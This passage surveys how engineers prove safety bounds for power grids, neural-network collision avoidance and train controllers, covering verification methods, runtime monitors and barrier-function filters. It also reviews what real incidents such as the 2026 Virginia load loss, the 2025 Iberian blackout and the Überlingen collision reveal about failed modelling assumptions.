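Grid operators also decide how much each power station should produce. The optimal power flow problem is to find the cheapest plan that meets demand without breaking the limits on voltages, lines and generators. The equations allow many plans that are each cheaper than any similar plan, so an ordinary search can stop at one that isn't the cheapest overall.

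*Global Optimization of Robust AC OPF* (Yin and Charitopoulos, 2026) presents a program that searches for a plan that is provably close to the cheapest and works for every demand within 1% of the forecast. The program finds a workable plan, whose cost is an upper limit on the lowest possible cost. It then gets a lower limit by solving an easier version of the problem with loosened equations, whose lowest cost can't be higher than the original's. Whenever it finds a demand for which the plan fails, it adds that case to the constraints. It keeps dividing the range of possible plans into smaller parts until the two limits almost meet.

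Yin and Charitopoulos report gaps below 0.01% on standard test networks. If a day's electricity costs $10 million, this means no other plan that meets the same requirements could save more than $1,000. The model includes voltages and line losses, which Chertkov's leaves out, but it does not cover whether the grid would reach the chosen operating point after a disturbance. The program is also slow, reaching its two-hour limit on two of the six networks in the results table even though all test networks had fewer than 500 buses.

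A similar pair of limits can show how good a controller is. In *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, Chertkov (2026) considers a simple generator controller on the 118-bus network after a severe loss of load, with random fluctuations at every bus. The controller is judged by a penalty that combines the disturbance to the grid with the control effort. To find a lower limit on this penalty, Chertkov adds hypothetical controls at the load buses. These can only reduce the lowest achievable penalty, and they make the problem solvable.

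When fluctuations are equal everywhere, the real controller performs at most 2.8% worse than the best possible one. When they are unequal, the gap between the controller and the calculated lower limit is 39%, but it shrinks to 1.2% if the calculation penalizes control less where fluctuations are larger, with the same total amount of control. A 39% gap does not prove that the controller is bad, because the lower limit may be far below the true optimum.

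These percentages are estimates, not strict bounds. The program finds the lower limit by random sampling, and sampling error tends to make this estimate too high, so the controller looks better than it is. Chertkov derives a version that rigorously accounts for sampling error, but reports that it is vacuous at the settings that occur in practice.

### Effects the models omit

The swing model treats K as a constant, although it depends on the voltages at both ends of the line. If both voltages fall by a tenth, K falls by 19%. In the one-line example, the largest certified jump would then be to 594 MW instead of 715 MW. Chertkov leaves out voltage changes because they need a different model, and points out that slow voltage recovery can overlap with the swings the certificate covers. Voltage changes contributed to the loss of about 3.8 GW of data center load in Virginia in July 2026 and to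 the Iberian blackout of 2025.

Protection systems disconnect lines, generators and loads when a measurement passes a set limit. Each disconnection changes the equations, and neither of Chertkov's tests accounts for disconnections after the initial event. A certificate that no line's angle passes 90° therefore does not show that every line stays in service, because some lines would disconnect long before that. In the RTS 96 trial, the critical line reached its heating limit at 11°. Albustami and colleagues treat the loss of a generator as a planned switch between two sets of equations, but their method cannot handle protection logic or controls that hit a hard limit, and they chose scenarios in which no control hit one.

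Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through converters, electronic devices whose response to a disturbance depends largely on software. Converters have no rotor, so they don't follow the swing equations unless their makers program them to imitate one. Albustami and colleagues leave converters to future work. The fast linear method includes them only in a simplified form that cannot bound their behavior in a large disturbance.

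## Neural networks in physical systems: checking them and overriding them

Most of the controllers described so far follow a formula or table that an engineer can inspect. A neural network's behavior depends instead on thousands or millions of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training until the network performs well on examples. Engineers like these networks because they are compact and fast. Networks totaling a few megabytes can replace a collision avoidance table hundreds of times larger, and a network trained on grid data can plan power generation thousands of times faster than a conventional solver. But good performance on examples does not limit what a network might do on other inputs.

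To maintain a physical guarantee in a system that uses a neural network, researchers can either prove a limit on the network's output for every possible input or leave the network unverified and let a simpler, verified component override it.

### Bounding the output

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up to get a sum z. In most of the networks below, it then outputs max(0, z), a rule called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. As long as no neuron's sum crosses zero, the network is a linear formula and easy to analyze. But 300 neurons can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to analyze one by one.

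Take a network with only two neurons and one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 and stays there, so the true maximum is 0.5. With hundreds of inputs nobody can plot the function, and a program has to find a limit in some other way:

- Interval arithmetic, which also appeared in the reactor studies, notes that the first term is at most 1 and the second at least 0. It concludes that y is at most 1.
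- Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Over this range, max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, x − 0.5) never falls below the line (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting one line from the other shows that y is at most 0.75.
- Branch and bound splits the problem where a neuron switches on. If x is negative, both neurons are off and y is 0. If x is positive, the first neuron outputs exactly x and the second at least x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5.

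In a larger network, the program passes such lines from layer to layer. This is quick, but each layer's lines depend on the ranges computed for the layer before, so the slack builds up. Splitting reduces the slack, but each split can double the work. If the program runs out of time, its bound is still sound but may be very loose.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that gives drones advice on turning, was the early test case for checking neural networks. Its lookup table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for the certified computers on many aircraft, so its developers trained 45 small networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. It then scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

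*Reluplex* (2017) presented a program that could prove statements about these networks. The program starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule for some neurons, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. The general-purpose solvers in the comparison failed on most of the test problems.

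The program checked ten properties. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close by and approaching from the left. Another property failed on 35 networks, because they tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. The program could not settle one property within the time limit, and another took about 110 hours of computing across 41 networks. The program used rounded arithmetic, so its results were not strictly sound. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

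Each of these properties covers a single decision, but ACAS Xu makes a new decision every second and the aircraft moves in between. Suppose a network alternated between a strong left turn and a strong right turn whenever an intruder was straight ahead. It would pass the test because it would never output "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. Three years after *Reluplex*, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

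### From single decisions to whole flights

A proof about a whole flight has to cover the closed loop of the network's advice, the aircraft's response, and the network's next advice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, regarded the earlier properties as sanity checks and attempted such a proof for two simplified systems of their own. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and bounded the network's advice in each cell. They then computed every state the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this until the encounter ended.

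They proved that the networks for turning and those for climbing or descending were safe as long as the aircraft's accelerations and turn rates stayed within set limits. But the turning networks covered only one pair of speeds, 200 and 185 ft/s, and the climbing and descending networks covered only intruders in level flight.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds by working backward from collisions. Their method first rounds the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive, so that only finitely many inputs are possible and a computer can run the network on each. It then takes a small group of collision states, computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and keeps only the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to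 the collision. It repeats these two steps, computing and filtering, until no states remain, which rules out those collisions, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where ACAS Xu is not yet active. In the second case, the networks allow a collision to develop from a normal start.

The method found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, a drone that responds instantly to commands and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which make collisions easier to avoid. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path.

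Random testing would have missed many of these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged 17 collisions each. When the aircraft were at different altitudes and converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. The developers had relied on the same number of simulated encounters to evaluate the networks.

Most of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes when they considered only drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Using the original networks, they found a collision at 964 ft/s. They also proved safety at the two fixed speeds Julian and Kochenderfer had used, so the favorable 2019 result is little evidence of safety at other speeds.

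The proof for fast drones also has gaps. It covers the networks with rounded inputs, not the originals, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks.

Collision avoidance is even harder to verify when the intruder maneuvers. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a tiny network to dodge an intruder that tries to intercept it. They divided the possible states into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 were critical, meaning that a wrong choice there could make a collision unavoidable. They could prove the network's choice safe in only 21,400 of the critical cubes, and over 90% of the other critical cubes contained a counterexample. Fewer than 10% of randomly sampled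 encounters entered a critical cube. This may help explain the result, since training mostly on ordinary encounters gives a network few examples of critical states.

### Networks that plan for the power grid

The avoidance networks either pass or fail, but for power grids, researchers have measured how far a network could violate the limits. Giraud and colleagues train networks to solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest safe plan for running the grid. One type of network predicts the voltage at every bus, and a short calculation then gives the line flows and generator outputs. On the largest test grid, it was about 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

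To find the worst case, the researchers used a verifier to check whether the violation of a limit could exceed a given value, then raised or lowered the value and checked again until time ran out. The verifier combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The check covered every pattern of demand with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. The table compares the proved bounds on violations with the largest violations among 5,000 test cases. All figures are multiples of the nominal voltage.

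| Grid | Ordinary network: worst in tests | Ordinary network: proved limit | Retrained network: worst in tests | Retrained network: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The ordinary neural network's limit for the 793-bus grid is useless because it rules out only violations of more than 53 times the nominal voltage, which no grid could experience.

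To retrain the networks, the computer calculated a quick linear bound on the worst violation after each round, then adjusted the weights to lower both that bound and the ordinary error. On the 793-bus system, training took 28 hours instead of 20, and the proved limit on the worst violation fell from 53 to 0.35.

Retraining mainly made the network much easier to bound, and did not necessarily make it safer. The true worst case lies between 0.01 and 53 for the ordinary network and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the retrained one. The ordinary network could therefore be the better of the two, and in the tests it was.

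A limit of 0.35 is also too loose for operators. If the permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05, the guarantee allows voltages from 0.60 to 1.40. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have to come down further. Some of the gap between 0.05 and 0.35 is probably there because the verifier often ran out of time before it could tighten the bound. Some of it may reflect real violations that the tests missed, because the test cases assumed that loads tend to rise and fall together, while the proof also covers a grid where half of them are at their maximum and half at their minimum.

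On the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the retrained network never predicts a flow above any power line's limit. On the larger grids, the proved violations of line limits fell to less than a seventh of their former size, but not to zero. Large violations of generator limits also remain possible. Giraud and colleagues consider these less serious because an operator can cap a generator's setting directly, although this would change the voltages and flows the network predicted.

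Another difficulty is that the proofs concern predicted voltages. These voltages imply a demand at every bus, which should equal the real demand. On 793 buses, the match at individual loads averaged 90% for the ordinary network and 85% for the retrained one. The real grid has to serve the real demand, so its voltages would differ from the predicted ones, and the guarantee does not cover the difference.

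The researchers' other type of network avoids this problem by predicting only generator settings. A conventional solver then calculates voltages that match the demand exactly. But the solver works by repeated approximation, and bound propagation cannot be applied to that process, so the verifier can bound only the generator settings.

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, shows that a network's predictions can differ greatly from the solutions to the real equations. He used an optimizer to find inputs that maximized the error of a 7.5-million-parameter network that predicts voltages and flows on a 14-bus grid. The largest voltage error he found was 0.08 times nominal. He also searched for the smallest change to a training example that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage, at least 0.94, when the true one was 0.90 or lower. Changing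 the voltage setting at one bus by 0.04 was enough in one case, and most cases needed changes to only two settings. Parker kept all the loads fixed, so even larger errors may exist.

On grids of realistic size, the worst case that a search like Parker's finds rarely matches the proved limit. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, calculated the largest correction that a network's plan could need to satisfy a simplified, linear model of the grid. The solver found the exact answer for grids with 3 and 14 buses. For 37 buses, the proved limit was at least 55% above the largest correction it found. If that correction was 100 MW, for example, the solver could at best rule out corrections above 155 MW.

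### A monitor and a backup controller

The alternative is to let the network do as it likes until it asks for something dangerous. Suppose an unverified network drives the train from the earlier examples. The train is moving at 40 m/s, its brakes slow it by 1 m/s², and something checks the network's choices once a second. The network has asked for an acceleration a. It is safe to grant this for one second if the remaining track is at least

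v²/2b + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + Tv)

This is Platzer and Quesel's braking condition, with the requested acceleration in place of the maximum. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² needs 860 m of clear track and coasting needs 840 m. If 850 m remain, the train may coast but not accelerate.

A check made during operation, like this one, is a runtime monitor. Choosing what to check is difficult. A monitor that checked only whether the train had passed the end of its authority would raise the alarm too late. ModelPlex, a method built into the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the right condition from a safety proof. Mitsch (2018), in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, explains that ModelPlex does most of the heavy computation in advance, including everything that involves differential equations. During operation, the monitor only has to do arithmetic on sensor readings and control commands, which a small computer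 can do in time. The monitor comes with its own proof that the verified model allows any action the monitor accepts.

In the simplex arrangement, a simple, verified backup controller takes over when the monitor rejects an action. For the train, the backup applies full brakes. With 850 m left, the train stops after 800 m, and the network can resume control once its outputs are acceptable again. Some proposals for general AI include a similar component, called a gatekeeper.

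The guarantee does not depend on the network, so the network can have billions of parameters, and engineers can retrain it without a new proof. But the arrangement does not guarantee good performance. If the network keeps issuing unsafe commands, the backup controller will keep braking, and the ride will be safe but very unpleasant for passengers.

### Proving that a network never needs the backup

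A monitor can also serve as the specification for a proof about the network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a verifier to check whether the network satisfies the condition derived by ModelPlex in every state covered by the original safety proof. If it does, the monitor would never reject the network's actions, and the original guarantee applies to the network. This guarantee has no time limit, whereas most closed-loop methods check the system's behavior only for a fixed number of seconds.

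Physical conditions contain squares and products, such as v², but verifiers for neural networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curves of these nonlinear terms between straight lines, run an ordinary verifier, and then check each apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

They tested the method on eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, one for each possible previous advisory. The specification was Jeannin and colleagues' safe region, and the intruder flew level. The networks for pilots last told "do not climb" or "do not descend" passed, though the "do not climb" network would have failed without the exact check. Each of the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe advice. In one example, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses this to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds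 later.

As with the original ACAS X table, a later advisory may resolve some of these cases. The passes are also limited in scope. The analysis ignored "clear of conflict" advisories, and a less thorough search found counterexamples for both successful networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, which they consider to be at the limit of current methods for verifying properties that cover all inputs. When a network fails verification, engineers can still use the list of unsafe regions to decide where to retrain the network or switch to a backup.

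### Control barrier functions

Switching from acceleration to full brakes is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. For the train, a natural choice is the spare track:

h = (m − z) − v²/2b

A filter then requires that h never shrink faster than γh, where γ is a constant that engineers choose. The closer the train gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at h = 0 it may not approach at all. At an acceleration a, the spare track shrinks at the rate v(1 + a/b), so this requirement limits the acceleration:

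a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

The filter leaves the network's acceleration unchanged if it satisfies the limit, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest acceleration that does. The table compares the two kinds of override for a network that always outputs 0.5 m/s². The train is moving at 40 m/s in every row, and γ is 1 per second.

| Track left | Monitor with backup controller | Barrier function filter |
|---|---|---|
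| 870 m | 0.5 m/s² (request granted) | 0.5 m/s² (request granted) |
| 850 m | −1 m/s² (full brakes) | 0.25 m/s² |
| 840 m | −1 m/s² | 0 m/s² (coast) |
| 820 m | −1 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |
| 800 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |

The filter's rule assumes continuous adjustment. If the filter set 0.25 m/s² at 850 m and held it for a full second, the train would overshoot by 16 cm. A filter that updates at intervals therefore needs a small extra margin.

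The filter that Albustami and colleagues designed for power grids works on this principle. For a voltage V with a permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05, they use h = (V − 0.95)(1.05 − V), which is positive inside the range. The mathematics is harder than for the train because a command to a generator affects the voltage only after passing through several control devices. On the 39-bus network, the command first appears in the fifth derivative of h, so the filter has to constrain that derivative. In the most demanding test, the filter took an average of 15 milliseconds per step, within the 20 that the simulation allowed, but the slowest step took 87.

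### Safe states, sensors and models

An override can work only if the system can reach a safe state. A train can stop and stay stopped, but an aircraft in flight can't. Jeannin and colleagues found billions of grid points at which no advisory was provably safe. A power grid also has to keep running while its controllers correct a problem.

When no permitted command satisfies all the conditions, Albustami and colleagues' filter relaxes them and picks a command that violates them as little as possible. The guarantee then no longer holds, though the filter may still help. In a simulation where the load on the 39-bus network rose by 15% in one second, the lowest supervised voltage was about 0.84 without the filter and 0.92 with it, still below the limit of 0.95. After the loss of a generator in the four-generator network, the filter reduced the largest frequency deviation only from about 0.66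 to 0.62 Hz, still above the limit of 0.5 Hz.

Both kinds of override depend on accurate sensors because they calculate with measured values. If the train's speedometer shows 38 m/s when the true speed is 40, the monitor will let the train coast with 760 m left. After another second, 720 m remain and the train needs 800 m to stop, so it overshoots by 80 m even though the monitor and the backup controller both worked perfectly. Engineers can allow for a 5% error by always assuming the highest speed consistent with the reading. For a train coasting at 40 m/s with a correct speedometer, the monitor would then require 929 m instead of 840 m. The grid filter needs far more information, including the internal state of every generator and its controls, and several derivatives of the load, and grid operators would have to estimate much of it.

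Finally, the model has to be right. Mitsch writes that once a system stops fitting its model, "all bets are off". Suppose the train's brakes have worn and slow it by only 0.6 m/s². ModelPlex can also produce monitors that compare what happens with what the model predicts, and such a monitor would detect the problem quickly. After one second of full braking, the speed should be at most 39 m/s, but the sensor shows 39.4. If the train began braking with 800 m left, it will pass the end of its authority at about 25 m/s, because it needs 1,333 m to stop. The backup controller can't prevent this because it is already applying full brakes.

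## What systems in service show about the limits of the models

The behavior of a system in service depends on physical faults, such as worn brakes, and also on people, including customers who choose their own equipment settings and crews who receive conflicting orders. Some metro lines run on formally proved software or designs. The grids and aircraft in the later cases had no such proofs, but engineers based their protection on models, and investigators have worked out which assumptions in those models failed.

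### Metro lines

Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. The developers of its safety software used the B method, in which programmers turn a mathematical specification into code step by step and prove each step correct. The proof shows that the software meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Software proven correct could still brake a train too late if the specification was wrong about when to brake.

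*System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes the French company ClearSy's proof that the design of the new control system for New York's Flushing line prevents collisions between trains, derailments at unlocked switches, and speeding.

The central claim is that every train always has a protection zone. The zones never overlap, they contain only locked switches, and each train can stay inside its zone using its own brakes. The last condition rules out cases where a train stays inside its zone only because it hits another train. Platzer and Quesel's proof used movement authorities in much the same way, but the Flushing proof also covers manually driven trains. If such a train passes a red signal, a trackside device called a trip stop triggers its emergency brakes, so its zone includes the farthest it could then run before stopping.

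The formal modeling and proof took only about a third of the work. Half went into finding the argument together with the system's designers, in ordinary language, and the rest into writing and checking documents. The main product was a book that lists every assumption in plain English and names the experts who can check it. The assumptions include:

- The brakes always deliver a guaranteed minimum force, even with the worst brake failures and slippery rails.
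- The track database gives the correct slopes, which can double the stopping distance.
- The two wheels that measure speed never slip at the same time.
- Nobody forges a radio message.
- A driver who restarts a failed train by hand goes slowly enough to stop within sight, as far as the next signal.

The first three concern physics and equipment, and the last two concern people. The proof does not cover the software's code or the internal wiring of the interlocking, the system that controls switches and signals.

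Writing an assumption down precisely can reveal that it is false. Sabatier and Burdy give a simplified example in which a dispatcher cancels a train's route. The safety argument rests on the assumption that the driver can see the signal until the train reaches it, and that the track equipment detects the train from that point on. In reality, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and detection starts slightly after it. If a train stops in this gap, its driver cannot see the signal turn red and the track equipment does not detect it, so the interlocking could unlock the switches ahead. The remedy is to start the detection zone very close to the signal.

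The service record can't confirm a proof like this. The safety target for head-on collisions is less than one per billion hours, or one per 114,000 years, and Sabatier and Burdy point out that some years without an accident are not enough to check it. Suppose 100 metro lines each ran for 25 years without a collision. At 95% confidence, that record would rule out only rates above about one collision per line in 830 years, almost 140 times the target. Confirming the target would take a total of about 340,000 accident-free years of operation across all lines.

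A clean record shows that the system has no flaw that causes frequent accidents, but not how much the proof contributed, because these lines also go through audits, tests and failure analysis.

### Data centers that left the grid

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire pulled loose from its fitting on a 230 kV power line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. The local utility, Dominion, suspects that badly tightened bolts made the fitting overheat. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 0.05 seconds. It then reconnected the line several times in case the fault had been temporary, and disconnected it each time. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports no malfunction in any of this equipment.

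Nearby data centers nevertheless switched to their backup power. About 24 seconds after the line first tripped, 2,970 MW of load left the grid. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave about a minute later. In total, the load on the grid operator PJM's network fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%.

These figures are preliminary and not fully consistent. The two waves add up to more than the total, and PJM's load reached its lowest point almost a minute before the time Dominion recorded for the second wave.

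The frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz, which is less than a fifth of the deviation that Albustami and colleagues allowed in their grid tests. PJM took nine minutes to bring generation and load back within the required balance, and the standard allows 30. According to PJM, the event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history but had no significant effect on reliability.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, had already reviewed a similar event from 2024.

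| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed on the 230 kV line | a lightning arrester | a wire fitting |
| Load lost | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| When the load returned | most of it hours later | within 30 minutes |

In the 2024 event, the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Each time, the local voltage dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than 0.07 seconds. Data centers have batteries for such dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid.

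The same mechanism may have contributed in 2026. The line had tripped four times in 21 seconds before the first wave disconnected, enough to trigger a counter set to three. Wharton names only a general likely cause, the data centers' poor "ride-through", or ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

Planners had assumed that customers would stay connected, or soon reconnect, if the grid's own protection cleared a fault correctly. That assumption depends on settings that data center owners and their suppliers choose, not on a law of physics. NERC notes that planners have traditionally prepared for sudden losses of generation, not for simultaneous losses of load on this scale. Chertkov's energy certificate can show whether a model grid survives a given loss of load, but an engineer has to supply the size of the loss.

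None of the owners necessarily made a mistake. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who designs data center power systems, argues that each transfer was a success for the data center because the computers kept running. The grid's automatic reconnection and the data centers' counters each worked as intended, but nobody had coordinated them.

One response is to add the missing behavior to planning models. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, advises planners who are unsure of a data center's settings to assume that it disconnects if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 0.02 seconds and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. All six dips in 2024 would have met this condition. An owner who can document better performance gets a more favorable model. Feng and colleagues make similarly cautious assumptions about unmeasured train brakes.

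Regulators are also writing new rules. ERCOT's ride-through requirements took effect on August 1, 2026. Six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first standards for data centers and similar loads by December 31. Those standards will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019 for wind and solar plants, which once had a similar problem.

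### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage tends to rise when power lines are lightly loaded. Operators hold it down with equipment and power plants that absorb reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. The table describes the collapse, using details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

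| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage begins to climb as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
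| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchrony with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects. |

Each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power. The voltage therefore rose further, which disconnected more plants.

Several things that should have stopped this chain did not. Most of Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. EPRI's *Iberian Blackout* (2025) notes that Spain had long required these plants to be able to control voltage, but the grid operator was not due to start using this capability until late 2025. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required.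 Shunt reactors also absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

The safety margin was also thin. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV at times, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection below the required level.

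The emergency plans were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, so they automatically disconnected customers. They had not allowed for a chain of plants disconnecting because of high voltage. On April 28 the plans disconnected customers as designed but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers also tends to lighten the load on power lines, which can raise the voltage further.

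Engineers already knew the physics involved. The panel simulated the event afterward and found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but more inertia could not have. The planners were wrong about how plants would behave, which people had determined through regulations, equipment settings and operating practice. Even a proof based on the official rules would not have covered this event, because some plants disconnected at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected. Operators could not see or control most rooftop solar systems, some of which also disconnected.

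The panel recommended changes to rules, equipment and emergency plans:

- Generators should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible.
- Shunt reactors should switch on automatically.
- Spain should keep its network between 380 and 420 kV, like the rest of Europe.
- Grid operators should check the protection settings at power plants.
- Emergency plans should respond to fast changes in voltage.

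These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

A blackout in North Macedonia three weeks later also involved high voltage, but its main cause was simpler: operators had not kept the network within its defined limit of 420 kV. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the voltage was already above that limit when it disconnected all the transformers between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks.

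### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at 36,000 ft on crossing paths near Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began to do so, TCAS advised them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advice, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 ft. All 71 people on both aircraft died.

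The TCAS advice was correct. In simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, the aircraft passed each other safely if both crews followed their first advisories. Even if the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's initial descent at 1,500 ft/min would have put about 700 ft between them.

The Tupolev's crew had reasons to trust the controller, who repeated the order and told them the other aircraft's altitude. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising them to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the regulations prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS advisory.

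The controller did not know that TCAS had issued advice. He was handling two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice his company's management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone.

TCAS was designed on the assumption that both crews would follow it, and the Tupolev's crew did not. Jeannin and colleagues' proof for ACAS X also assumes that the pilot follows the system's advice, so it would not have covered the Tupolev.

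The version by Cleaveland and colleagues allows the other aircraft to maneuver, so it could in principle cover the Boeing. But the Tupolev was descending at about 1,800 ft/min, so the Boeing would have needed to descend at about 3,300 ft/min to pull away at 1,500 ft/min, and it reached only about 2,600 ft/min.

BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of what a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It also recommended that TCAS send its advisories to controllers automatically, and that Zurich always have at least two controllers on active duty.

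Engineers had designed a change to the TCAS software before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modified TCAS reversed its first advice, and the aircraft passed safely if the Boeing's crew followed the new advice. The change makes TCAS less dependent on both crews complying, though at least one still has to. The new rule is instead meant to change how pilots behave so that the original assumption holds.

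### Cases that nobody investigates

These three events have detailed reports because they were large or deadly. ENTSO-E's expert panels have a legal mandate to investigate major incidents, but usually no one publishes a report when the voltage rises and every power plant stays connected, or when two crews follow TCAS and land safely. The reports therefore show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it does.

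They also can't show whether assumptions about people fail more often than assumptions about physics. People made the failed assumptions in all three cases, but at T2 Laboratories the engineers had left out a chemical reaction. Some failures also cause no harm and go unnoticed. If a train's brakes are weaker than its controller was designed for but the track ahead is clear, there is no accident to investigate.

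Smaller events can fill part of this gap. The 2024 load loss in Virginia did little harm, but NERC identified the counting schemes and warned that the risk would grow as more data centers connected. Two years later, customers' equipment still disconnected more than twice as much load. Savalia cites a NERC count of two data center losses above 1,000 MW in 2025, and many more above 100 MW.

Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the times when nothing went wrong. NERC advises grid operators to watch for load losses whenever a fault occurs. According to Power Magazine, the Iberian panel recommended checking every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation. If operators also recorded the faults during which all generators and loads stayed connected, planners could estimate how often their assumptions hold.

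## Road traffic: bounds that depend on how people behave

A car moves by the same simple mechanics as a train, and engineers can measure its brakes just as well. But no signalling system reserves a stretch of road for each car, and every nearby driver can brake, turn or change lanes at will. Cleaveland and colleagues handled a similar problem with freely maneuvering aircraft by bounding the intruder's acceleration. On a highway, the other vehicle may be only a meter away, and a bound based on what it can physically do leaves almost no room to drive.

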